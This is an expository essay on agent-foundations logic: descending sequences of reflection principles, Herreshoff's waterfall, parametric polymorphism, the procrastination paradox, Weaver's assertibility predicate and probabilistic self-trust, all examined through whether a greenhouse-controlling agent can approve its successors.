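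Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, studied a sequence in which each theory proves much more about the next, namely every instance of uniform reflection. Łełyk and Walsh give a short version of the construction, which uses ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, as a kind of alarm. Starting from PA, it looks like this:

- If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, Tₙ is PA plus uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁.
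- Otherwise, Tₙ is just PA.

The definition of each theory mentions the next one, which is legitimate for the same reason that the sentence L in Löb's proof could mention itself. If ZF is consistent, the alarm never goes off and the sequence never reaches plain PA. It may seem that such theories have nothing to stand on and might all be inconsistent, but they aren't:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction. Then Tₙ is PA, and T₀ is PA with n levels of reflection, which ZF can prove consistent.
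2. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. In other words, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.
3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZF could confirm this by checking the proof of the contradiction. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do. So T₀ is consistent.
4. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If that were false, T₀ could find the contradiction in T₁ and would itself be inconsistent. So T₁ is consistent, and the same argument then applies to T₂, T₃ and the rest.

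The argument also works if each theory adds only the statement that the next one is consistent. Every added axiom is then true, so all the theories are sound, as in the result of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. PA can't prove that this sequence keeps descending, because it would first have to prove that ZF is consistent.

Visser contrasts these sequences with the ascending ones that Turing and Feferman studied, which someone can develop by repeatedly reflecting on what they already accept. Descending sequences "rest on presumption" because someone who accepts T₀ claims to know that T₁ is reliable, and the case for T₁ depends on T₂ in the same way, with no final theory to support the others. The waterfall construction, an attempt to build agents on such a sequence, uses a similar alarm.

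### How much trust is too much

Some properties are stronger than consistency but weaker than full soundness, and only some of them allow endless sequences. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement that puts n alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", beginning with "for every", in front of a mechanical check. Ordinary consistency is the case n = 0. Equivalently, a theory is n-consistent if all its theorems with n+1 such blocks are true, and this definition is easier to apply to an agent. The examples below treat the greenhouse as a program that a computer can simulate moment by moment.

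| Property | Theorems that must be true | Example | Can a computer generate an endless sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | For every x, P(x) | The temperature never falls below freezing. | Yes |
| 1-consistency | For every x there is a y | After every fault, the heater restarts. | Yes |
| 2-consistency | For every x there is a y such that for every z | For every margin of error, there is a time after which the temperature stays within it. | No |

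The last column shows whether there can be an endless sequence of theories in which each theory has the property and proves that the next one has it. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved the answers for 1-consistency and 2-consistency in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*.

Their proof for 2-consistency is short. Let D be the statement that some program lists an endless sequence of theories, all containing PA, in which T₀ is 2-consistent and each theory proves the next one 2-consistent. The plan is to add D to PA and show that the resulting theory, PA+D, proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA+D must then be inconsistent, so PA refutes D. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* describes the same strategy for ruling out other kinds of endless descent. Reasoning in PA+D:

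1. Take a program of the kind D describes and drop the first theory from its list. The new list begins with T₁.
2. Let S be the statement that every theory on the new list contains PA and proves the next one 2-consistent. S is true. It has the form "for every x there is a y", because it says that for every place on the list there are certain proofs.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with every true statement of that form. T₀ plus S is therefore consistent.
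4. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. So T₀ plus S proves that the new list has everything D asks for, and hence proves D.
5. T₀ plus D is therefore consistent. T₀ contains PA, so PA+D is consistent.

The argument fails at step 3 if the theories are only 1-consistent. A 1-consistent theory is always compatible with true statements of the form "for every x, P(x)", but S is more complicated. The same step explains the restriction that Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found. If PA proves S, so does T₀, because T₀ contains PA, and step 3 is no longer needed. A similar argument then rules out the sequence even for ordinary consistency.

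The proof also shows that each of Visser's theories proves ZF inconsistent. The argument above can be carried out in each theory, so each proves that an endless descent of this kind is impossible. But each also proves that the descent would be endless if ZF were consistent. An agent that used T₀ could fully trust its successor's theory, but it would expect a contradiction in set theory, and it would be wrong if ZF is consistent.

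For 1-consistency, Pakhomov and Walsh build an endless sequence of theories by counting down from a number that doesn't exist. The nth theory has an axiom stating that a certain fragment of PA proves a false statement of the form "some number passes this check". The axiom also states that if p is the code of that proof, one can start from a weak theory of arithmetic and add the 1-consistency principle p−n times. The axiom is false because there is no such proof. But for any given number, the theories can prove that p is larger, so the countdown p, p−1, p−2 can continue without ever reaching 0. Despite the false axiom, all the theories' theorems of the form "for every x there is a y" are true.

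A construction by Łełyk and Walsh does the same with true axioms, provided that the designer starts from a sound theory.

### Sequences that no computer can generate

Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov each asked whether an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories becomes possible if the computer has outside help, such as correct answers about whether any given program halts. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how the sequence specifies its theories. Such a sequence exists if a formula describes each theory's axioms, but not if the sequence gives each theory as a program that lists its axioms, at least when each theory can prove that the sequence supplies a next program.

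The sequences that do exist use a more demanding test than Visser's. In the simplest version, Tₙ adds the 2-consistency of the next theory only if no proof with a code up to n in a certain strong theory proves a false statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y, ...". The strong theory proves no false statements of this form, so the test always passes. An ordinary computer could therefore print the axioms of every Tₙ without running the test. But the theories can't all prove that the test passes, because each would then prove the next *program* 2-consistent, which Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem rules out.

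So an agent using any theory in this sequence can approve whatever fits a description, but it can't prove that a particular program fits that description. Turing's PA′ raised the same difficulty, since someone could accept PA without knowing that PA′ had the same axioms. The sequence is therefore of little use to an agent that wants to approve a successor by reading its code.

If each theory must prove a stronger form of soundness for the next, no endless sequence exists, however it is described. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories that can talk about sets of numbers, and require the truth of every theorem that begins "for every set of numbers" and otherwise quantifies only over numbers. They prove that there is no endless sequence of theories meeting this requirement, computable or not, in which each proves that the next meets it. Every theory that meets it therefore has a rank, which measures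 how far such a sequence can descend from it, and for a large class of theories the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves a closely related result by showing that the ordinal falls each time one theory proves the next one sound in this sense. For agents that need this much trust in their successors, the descent is therefore finite whether or not they use the numbered levels.

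If a designer uses only familiar theories, the line of successors will probably be finite, even if each theory only has to prove the next one consistent. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, reports that all known endless descents use self-reference or other special tricks, and that the theories mathematicians use in practice don't seem to allow any. Nobody has proved this, because nobody has a precise definition of a natural theory.

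### Agents with simple safety goals

None of these papers is about agents, but the gap between 1-consistency and 2-consistency suggests that an agent with a simple enough goal could have an endless sequence of successors. Suppose A1 reasons in T₀, A0 reasons in T₁, and the goal G is that the simulated greenhouse never falls below freezing. A0 performs an act b only if T₁ proves D(b) → G, meaning that if A0 performs b, the temperature never falls below freezing. If that statement were false, A0 would perform b and the temperature would then fall below freezing within some finite stretch of the simulation. T₁ could prove that this happens, which contradicts the statement it had already proved, so T₁ would be inconsistent.

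A1 therefore needs to know only that T₁ is consistent, and T₀ can prove that. A1 can now take the step that the Löbian obstacle blocked, for every act that A0 might choose. A0 can approve its own successor in the same way. With 1-consistency, the agents could also pursue goals such as restarting the heater after every fault. Each theory is weaker than the one before, but all of them contain PA, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on keep falling without going below zero.

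The designer still has to take something on trust, because PA alone can't prove that every agent in the line will be able to approve the next. With the ZF alarm, the designer also has to believe that ZF is consistent. Most mathematicians do, but the agents can't check this. The guarantee covers only theorems of the right form, so A1 couldn't rely on everything A0 proved about the greenhouse.

For a goal such as eventually keeping the temperature within any given margin of error, an agent seems to need 2-consistency, which no infinite computable sequence can supply. But the theorem may leave a way out, because it rules out trust in *all* statements of that complexity, and an agent with one fixed goal needs to trust its successor only about statements that concern that goal.

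## Can successors stay equally strong if each trusts a little less?

An agent whose only goal is to keep a greenhouse above freezing can hand over to successors indefinitely, because its theory only has to prove that the successor's theory is consistent. An agent with a more complicated goal needs to know that its successor's conclusions are true. Here, one theory trusts another if it proves the other's uniform reflection principle. The numbered levels PA+α provide this trust, but they allow only finitely many handovers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents contains two constructions without this limit, and both make the trust conditional.

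### Trusting the next theory outright

The simplest idea is an endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which Tₙ is PA plus trust in Tₙ₊₁. For every formula φ, Tₙ has the axiom

∀x(□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ means "Tₙ₊₁ proves". No theory trusts itself, and each has the same kind of axioms as the one before, so the successors seem to lose nothing. But every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Let χ be the statement that they all are.

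1. Suppose PA proves χ. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also trusts Tₙ₊₁, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
3. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what χ states.

PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves that if PA proves χ, then χ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ. Since PA's theorems are true, χ is true.

Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gets the same result from a general theorem by Will Sawin. By that theorem, any circular definition of this kind fits only one sequence of theories, apart from differences in how the axioms are written. A sequence of inconsistent theories fits this definition, because a theory that trusts an inconsistent theory must accept 0 = 1. So no sequence of consistent theories fits it.

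The contradiction resembles the philosopher Stephen Yablo's paradox, in which people stand in an endless queue and each says that everyone further back is wrong. If one person is right, everyone behind them is wrong, including the next person. But the next person said that everyone further back is wrong, so the next person is also right. So nobody in the queue can be right, but then what each of them said is true. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* draws this comparison for a sequence of predicates in which each expresses truth for sentences that use only later predicates. With these predicates, each theory could prove the next one sound, which would lead back to the inconsistent sequence.

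An agent with a theory like this would be dangerous. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that takes a safe default action unless it can prove that an alternative is at least as good. If the agent's theory trusted itself, Löb's theorem would let the agent prove that every possible act, including opening all the greenhouse vents during a frost, is at least as good as the default.

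### Herreshoff's waterfall

Herreshoff's waterfall attaches a condition to the trust. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", the set theory that served as an alarm in Visser's sequence. Tₙ is now PA plus, for every formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → ∀x(□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)).

If ZF is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by checking that number. Every Tₙ contains PA, so it can also prove ψ(n), drop the condition, and trust Tₙ₊₁ completely. An agent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁, whatever goal they share, and the successor can likewise approve the next one.

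PA can't prove ∀n ψ(n), because this amounts to the consistency of ZF. So PA can't prove that every theory in the sequence trusts the next, and the argument against the first sequence fails here at step 2.

The waterfall is consistent for the same reason as Visser's sequence. If ZF were inconsistent, ψ(n) would fail for some n, and T₀ would amount to PA with finitely many levels of reflection, which ZF can prove consistent. The rest of the argument is the same.

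But the theories also prove a false statement, which we can find by slightly changing the first argument. Let χ′ be the statement that every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

1. Suppose PA proves χ′. Then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent.
2. Add to Tₙ the assumption that ZF is consistent. This assumption implies ψ(n), so Tₙ can now trust Tₙ₊₁ and conclude that ZF is inconsistent.
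3. The assumption has led to its own denial, so Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent without it. This holds for every n, which is what χ′ states.

PA proves χ′, again by Löb's theorem. So the condition that keeps the theories consistent also makes all of them prove that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent could act on this mistake. Suppose a program searches for contradictions in ZF, and a heater switches on if it finds one. An agent in the waterfall can prove that the heater will eventually come on. If its goal is for the heater to come on, it will be satisfied with this arrangement, even though the heater never will if ZF is consistent.

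The theorem on 2-consistency shows that some error was unavoidable. If Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent. That claim has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z", and a 2-consistent theory proves only true statements of that form. So if Tₙ were 2-consistent, Tₙ₊₁ and every later theory would be too. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no computer can generate a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Therefore, if a computable sequence has each theory fully trusting the next, every theory in it must prove some false statement of that form or a simpler one.

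That theorem doesn't require an error as simple as the waterfall's false claim that a certain search will succeed. Łełyk and Walsh point out that Visser's theories, which use nearly the same alarm, aren't even 1-consistent.

### Trusting only simple statements

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* removes the error by reducing the trust. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁). If ZF is consistent, the sequence is sound and suits simple safety goals, such as "do not destroy the world".

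The alarm can be defined to go off at a contradiction in T₀ itself, without mentioning ZF. If T₀ were inconsistent, the alarm would go off, and T₀ would be equivalent to PA with finitely many consistency statements added. Anyone who believes all of those theories are consistent can therefore accept the whole sequence.

Each theory proves everything the next one does, and also proves the next one consistent, so the successors keep losing theorems. But Fallenstein notes that their proof-theoretic ordinals can't fall forever, so from some point on all the successors have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal never drops. This fits the fact that adding true consistency statements to PA leaves its ordinal at ε₀.

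Fallenstein and Soares show that this limited trust also covers many comparisons of value. Suppose an agent gives each hour a score between 0 and 1, multiplies the scores by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and adds them up. Opening the vents scores 0 in the first hour, so its total can't exceed 1/2. Leaving them closed scores 1 in each of the first two hours, so its total is at least 3/4. The scores from those two hours are therefore enough to refute the claim that opening the vents is at least as good.

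Any false claim of this kind fails after finitely many hours, because the remaining hours eventually count for too little to reverse the result. If a computer can calculate the score for each hour, the claim has the form "for every n, P(n)", and the agent can trust its successor's proof of it.

### Parametric polymorphism

In Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works in the same way for many types of data. In a simple version, the theory P is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. For every formula φ, P has the axiom

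κ > 0 → ∀x(□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ−1)),

where □ means "P proves". P trusts its own proofs, but only after lowering κ by one. For example, if P proves that a battery lasts for κ hours, and κ is greater than 0, then P can conclude that the battery lasts for κ−1 hours.

P is sound in the sense that all its theorems are true whichever whole number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number.

- **κ = 0.** The new axioms begin with "if κ > 0", so they are all true. The axioms of PA are true as well, and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem of P is true when κ is 0.
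- **From k to k+1.** Suppose every theorem of P is true when κ is k, and now let κ be k+1. The new axioms claim that if P proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, k) is true. This follows from the supposition. So the axioms are true when κ is k+1, and therefore the theorems are too.

An agent can use P to approve successors if its goal is to keep the greenhouse above freezing for κ steps, starting with the present one. Each agent acts only if P proves that the action will achieve this goal. The builder reasons as follows.

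1. If κ is 0, the goal asks for nothing.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the present step must be safe. The builder checks this directly.
3. The successor takes over at the next step. It will act only if P proves that its act keeps the greenhouse safe for κ steps from then.
4. By P's trust in its own proofs, the successor's act will keep the greenhouse safe for κ−1 steps.
5. The present step and the next κ−1 steps make κ steps, so the builder may hand over.

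The successor has the same theory and the same rule, so it can repeat the argument at the next handover. The line of successors can continue forever without getting weaker.

But P proves no more ordinary arithmetic than PA does. If a theorem of P doesn't mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout its proof makes all the new axioms trivial and leaves a proof in PA. So all the agents are equally strong, but none can prove Goodstein's theorem.

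### What "safe for κ steps" leaves out

If P proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, the plan is safe forever, because the theorem is true for every value of κ. The designer can conclude this from the soundness proof, but the agent can't, because it knows only that κ is some whole number. As far as the agent can prove, its successors might become unreliable after κ steps, and it doesn't object because its goal covers only those steps.

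The agent also can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since every theorem of P is true when κ is 0. So it can't use its trust in its successors to prove that a plan will provide even two days of safety. This seriously limits an agent that has to weigh plans by expected value. If a tomato crop takes 90 days, the agent needs some reason to think the greenhouse will last that long.

The designer can't add the axioms κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on, because they would make P inconsistent. P could prove that, for every n, it proves κ > n. Since P trusts its own proofs, it could then prove that κ−1 is greater than every n, including κ itself.

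Goals that require something to happen are also difficult. P can't prove that a switched-off heater will come on within κ steps, because if κ were 0, the heater would already have to be on. An agent can still plan for a fixed time, such as tomorrow at noon, if it can work out what will happen without relying on general trust in its successor.

### Replacing the number with an ordinal

In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy, an agent foundations researcher who posted as Squark, tried to remove some of these limits. Kosoy first moved κ from the goal to the rule for acting. The agent can ask an oracle, a device whose workings it can't inspect, whether κ is greater than n. The oracle always answers yes. The agent can use these answers when deciding whether to act, but they aren't axioms of its theory, so they don't produce the contradiction above.

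Because the agent's theory still treats κ as a finite number, the agent expects the oracle to answer "no" one day, after which the agent's descendants would be unable to build equally strong successors. The agent has no way to discover that this expectation is wrong.

In a follow-up, Kosoy let κ be an ordinal. An agent that had established that κ was at least ω would expect the line of successors to continue forever. A commenter objected that a descending sequence of ordinals can't be infinite. Kosoy replied that the oracle's answers change at each handover, so the ordinal never decreases.

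Kosoy later found a different error. The proof that an agent can trust its successor replaces κ with κ−1, which may not exist, since no ordinal is immediately below ω. Kosoy left the post online with a note that the construction doesn't work, although the earlier version with whole numbers wasn't affected. Fallenstein had meanwhile found a more modest use for ordinals in parametric polymorphism, which lets an agent pursue a goal it must eventually achieve while putting off the choice of deadline.

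### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. Each day the agent in charge either presses the button or leaves it to the next day's agent. It waits only if it can prove that waiting will lead to someone pressing the button later.

Let the agents use the waterfall, so that the agent on day n reasons in Tₙ. It can argue as follows.

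1. If I wait, tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, the goal is achieved.
3. If it waits, it will have proved in Tₙ₊₁ that waiting leads to someone pressing the button. I trust Tₙ₊₁, so someone will press it.
4. So if I wait, someone will press the button.

The agent leaves the button for a later agent to press, without identifying which one will. Every later agent can use the same argument to wait, so nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

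The waterfall allows this because its theories prove a falsehood. Each agent expects a later agent to find a contradiction in ZF. The agent that found it would have only PA to reason with, and would press the button if it couldn't prove that another agent would.

An agent with a sound theory can't fall into the trap, because if it proves that waiting leads to someone pressing the button, someone will. This protects Fallenstein's sequence and parametric polymorphism, whose agents can't prove step 4 and so press the button on the first day. The numbered levels are also safe, because with one handover a day, an agent at PA+1,000 puts the job off for only 1,000 days, until an agent at PA has to do it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore say the Löbian obstacle is how ordinary set theory solves the paradox, since an agent that can't trust its successor has to press the button itself.

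The paradox can also affect agents without a theory of this kind. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult it. An agent must press the button if the chance that a later agent will press it is below 100%, and otherwise it may choose. Suppose the chance that anyone presses from day n onwards is below 100%. Then the chance from day n+1 onwards is also below 100%, so the agent on day n must press, which contradicts the supposition. The oracle must therefore give 100% for every day. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent with its own rules even if nobody ever presses.

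The trouble arises only with goals that can fail without failing on any particular day, such as getting the button pressed. Even if nobody ever presses it, there is no day on which the goal has failed, because someone could still press it the next day. The greenhouse would freeze on a particular day, so agents can't hide that failure by passing the job on. Kosoy accepted that the version with an oracle is open to the paradox, but argued that this isn't a severe problem because designers can restrict agents to goals whose failure shows up within a finite time.

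Discounting has a similar effect. If pressing the button on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ, then on day 0 pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses. With discounting, events in the far future can change the total value only slightly. In the original problem, pressing on day one trillion is worth as much as pressing today, but never pressing is worth nothing.

Not everyone wants to discount in this way. In the comments on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the post's author asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely. Discounting misrepresents the goal of someone who answers no.

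A commenter there finds it hard to take the paradox seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail in them. The reply is that a person immediately sees that someone has to press the button, so a formal account of good reasoning should capture this. The paradox also raises a more practical concern, because a finite world solves the problem only if the last agent knows that it is the last. If the power fails without warning on day 5,000, agents that expected an endless line of successors will never have pressed the button.

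### Weaver's assertibility predicate

The constructions so far restrict which theory an agent trusts, or what it concludes from that trust. Weaver instead changes what an agent means when it calls a statement correct. The new predicate As(φ) means that φ is assertible, or that someone could give a perfect rational justification for it. Among the axioms are

φ → As(φ),

As(φ → θ) → (As(φ) → As(θ)),

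and the rule that if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. Weaver leaves out the release principle, As(φ) → φ. Its purpose would be to affirm all justifications at once, including any that rely on the principle itself. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for statements that mention assertibility.

Without these two principles, a sentence that denies its own assertibility causes no contradiction. Let L be equivalent to ¬As(L). If L were true, As(L) would follow from the first axiom and ¬As(L) from the definition of L. So L is false, and the argument stops there. Adding the release principle would make the system inconsistent, because the falsity of L would then imply ¬As(L), which is equivalent to L.

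Weaver adds one more axiom, stating that all the others are assertible. The system can then go through any of its own proofs line by line. The axioms are assertible and each step of logic preserves assertibility, so the last line is assertible. The system therefore proves the single statement that all its theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system can't infer φ from As(φ).

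Weaver connects this to action with a new rule, under which As(φ) permits whatever φ permits. The machine M, which could prove only that each instance of "the pressure is safe" was provable, can now infer that each instance is assertible, and therefore that the general statement is assertible. M may then open the valve. If M has proved "A, or T proves A", each half implies As(A), so M may also do whatever A permits.

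A designer has a good reason to accept the rule. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended system never proves As(φ) for a false statement φ of arithmetic. The same is true of As(As(φ)) and of any larger finite number of repetitions of As.

Handing over control requires more. If the successor acts when it proves that its act makes the goal G assertible, the builder can infer only that G is assertibly assertible, which is one step further from G. Weaver handles the extra step with an infinite list of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent, the builder, needs a proof that its act leads to G with κ₁ repetitions of "it is assertible that" in front. The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions, and the builder's extra step brings the total to κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. Each agent can therefore approve the next, and they all use the same system.

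No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because a countdown from any whole number eventually reaches 0. The axioms are still consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of them if the countdown starts high enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a more standard solution.

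The guarantee against false conclusions covers any fixed number of repetitions, but not κ₁ of them, so the procrastination argument works here too. If tomorrow's agent presses the button, "someone presses it" is true and therefore assertible with as many repetitions as the rule requires. If tomorrow's agent waits, it has a proof with κ₂ repetitions, which gives today's agent the κ₁ repetitions it needs. So every agent may wait, in which case nobody presses the button.

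### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach looks for logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. To get them, Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, the axiom that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. This axiom corresponds to P3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach keeps the principles that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that whatever it knows is true.

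In the first of the two proposed logics, an agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. In the second, it believes φ only if it doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ, which is a weaker requirement. The aim is to describe a cautious agent that takes its beliefs seriously but doesn't assume they all amount to knowledge.

A small example shows that Löb's theorem fails for belief in these logics. Suppose an agent is sure that the heater is off and that it doesn't believe the heater is on. Then it also believes "if I believe the heater is on, then it is on", because that statement is true whenever the agent lacks the belief. Löb's theorem would require the agent to believe that the heater is on, but it doesn't believe this.

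However, dropping positive introspection doesn't keep the logic of knowledge consistent if the logic also allows self-referential sentences, which Ahrenbach argues it should. Let γ be "the agent doesn't know γ". If the agent knew γ, then γ would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know γ. This is what γ states, so the logic has proved γ. Both logics include the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows γ, which is a contradiction.

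The philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of this paradox in 1960 that doesn't use positive introspection. To avoid it, Ahrenbach's logics would also have to give up the principle that knowledge is true, give up the rule that the agent knows every theorem, or exclude sentences like γ. The argument doesn't apply to belief alone, because beliefs can be false.

### How the constructions compare

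We can compare the proposals using Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements. Weaver's result about the second requirement means that no entry in the third column can be an unqualified yes.

| Construction | Approves successors without end | Goes from each case being provable to all cases being true | Relies on what it knows it could prove | Relies on another sound reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
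| Waterfall | Yes, for any goal, but with a false theorem | Only for proofs in the next theory or a later one | No | Only if the reasoner uses the next theory or a later one |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Yes, for goals that can fail only at a definite time | As above, and only for statements of the form "for every n, P(n)" | No | As above, with the same restriction on statements |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals that cover κ steps | If κ > 0, and with κ lowered by one | If κ > 0, and with κ lowered by one | If κ > 0, and with κ lowered by one |
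| Weaver's assertibility system | Yes, but only the assertibility of the goal follows | For permission to act | For permission to act | For permission to act |
| Löb-safe logics | Not addressed | Not addressed | For knowledge, but with a contradiction if sentences like γ are allowed | Not addressed |

Parametric polymorphism comes closest to equal successors, because every successor has the same sound theory and the same rule for acting. It achieves this by giving the agent a goal whose length the agent doesn't know. That may be acceptable for a greenhouse that should never freeze, since the plan is safe forever if the proof succeeds. It is much less suitable for an agent that has to decide whether a crop is worth planting.

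## Can an agent that reasons in probabilities trust itself?

Someone who thinks the greenhouse is 95% likely to last 90 days may be confident enough to plant tomatoes without a proof that it will. The agents in the earlier constructions mostly acted on proofs, so they needed all their successors' theorems to be true. An agent that acts on probabilities only needs to expect that about nine in ten of the statements its successor considers 90% likely will be true, and it can hold its later self to the same standard.

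### Where Löb's argument breaks

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues take this as a sign that results about agents and their successors could be much simpler in that setting.

Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner gives to φ, and suppose its language has a symbol for P, so it can reason about its own probabilities. We can replace "φ is provable" with "P(φ) is at least 90%", or some other threshold. Two of the three conditions in Löb's proof carry over easily. If the reasoner proves φ, it can prove that P(φ) is above any threshold short of 100%. The probability that a conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false, so if P(φ → ψ) is at least 99% and P(φ) is at least 95%, then P(ψ) is at least 94%.

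The remaining condition, P3, lets a theory derive □□φ from □φ. Its probabilistic counterpart holds only with a slightly lower bound. If P(φ) is at least 91%, the reasoner can be nearly certain that P(φ) is at least 90%, or even 90.99%, but not that it is at least 91%.

Suppose the reasoner has proved "if P(φ) is at least 80%, then φ". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 90%, then φ".

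1. Suppose P(L) is at least 91%.
2. Then the reasoner is at least 99% sure that P(L) is at least 90%. **(This is P3 with slack.)**
3. It is also at least 99% sure that L implies "if P(L) is at least 90%, then φ", because that is what L means.
4. The doubts add up to at most 9 + 1 + 1 = 11%, so P(φ) is at least 89%.
5. That is above 80%, so φ.

The reasoner has proved "if P(L) is at least 91%, then φ". To continue Löb's argument, it would need to prove "if P(L) is at least 90%, then φ", which is L itself. Its proof doesn't cover the case where P(L) is at least 90% but below 91%. Reducing the slack narrows this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

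This shows only that one proof fails, but a simple example refutes the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The reasoner can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that P(0 ≠ 1) is at least 99%. If it knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100%, it can also prove that P(0 = 1) is at most 1%. It can therefore refute "P(0 = 1) is at least 50%", and because a false condition implies anything, it can prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 50%, then 0 = 1". If the probabilistic version held, the reasoner could then prove 0 = 1, which it can disprove.

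That example falls far short of general trust. The modified box □′ also let a theory prove something like its own consistency, but that didn't help the builder A1. But a probabilistic reasoner doesn't need the general principle that whatever it considers 90% likely is true, since about one in ten of those statements ought to be false. Two reasoners that use the same P need to trust each other only to within a small error. If they can choose how small, they can make the errors shrink fast enough along a line of successors that the total stays small.

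Losing Löb's theorem also means losing its guarantee that two copies of FairBot would cooperate. The reference entry *Löb's theorem* mentions a possible substitute, Payor's lemma, which states that if a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then it proves φ. Since φ implies □φ → φ, the theory proves that □φ implies □(□φ → φ), which by assumption implies φ. So the theory proves □φ → φ, hence □(□φ → φ), and hence φ. This proof doesn't use P3, and it still works if the box means "is at least 90% likely", provided the reasoner knows that a statement is never more likely than its consequences.

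### A probability for "my probability is below one half"

All this assumes that a suitable P exists, which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a language can't define its own truth.

P must be coherent, meaning that one can spread a total weight of 1 over certain assignments of true or false to all the sentences of the language so that P(φ) is the weight of the assignments in which φ is true. The assignments allowed are those that respect logic and the axioms of some theory T. Theorems of T therefore get probability 1 and contradictions get 0.

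The symbol P inside the language should also describe the actual assignment. Ideally, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows that this is impossible. Let G be equivalent to P(G) < 1. If P(G) is below 1, the principle makes the reasoner certain of that, and hence certain of G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1, and the principle implies that it is. Christiano and the others therefore keep only one direction:

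if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Now let G be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half".

- Suppose P(G) is 0.4. That lies between 0.3 and 0.45, so the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below one half. It is therefore certain of G, and P(G) is 1.
- Suppose P(G) is 0.6. Then the reasoner is certain that P(G) is above one half. It is therefore certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0.
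- So P(G) can only be one half. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on, but the principle doesn't make it certain that P(G) is exactly one half.

Because G is equivalent to P(G) < ½, the reasoner assigns probability ½ to P(G) being very slightly below ½ and the other ½ to P(G) being ½ or very slightly more. It knows P(G) to any precision short of perfect, and the contradiction never arises.

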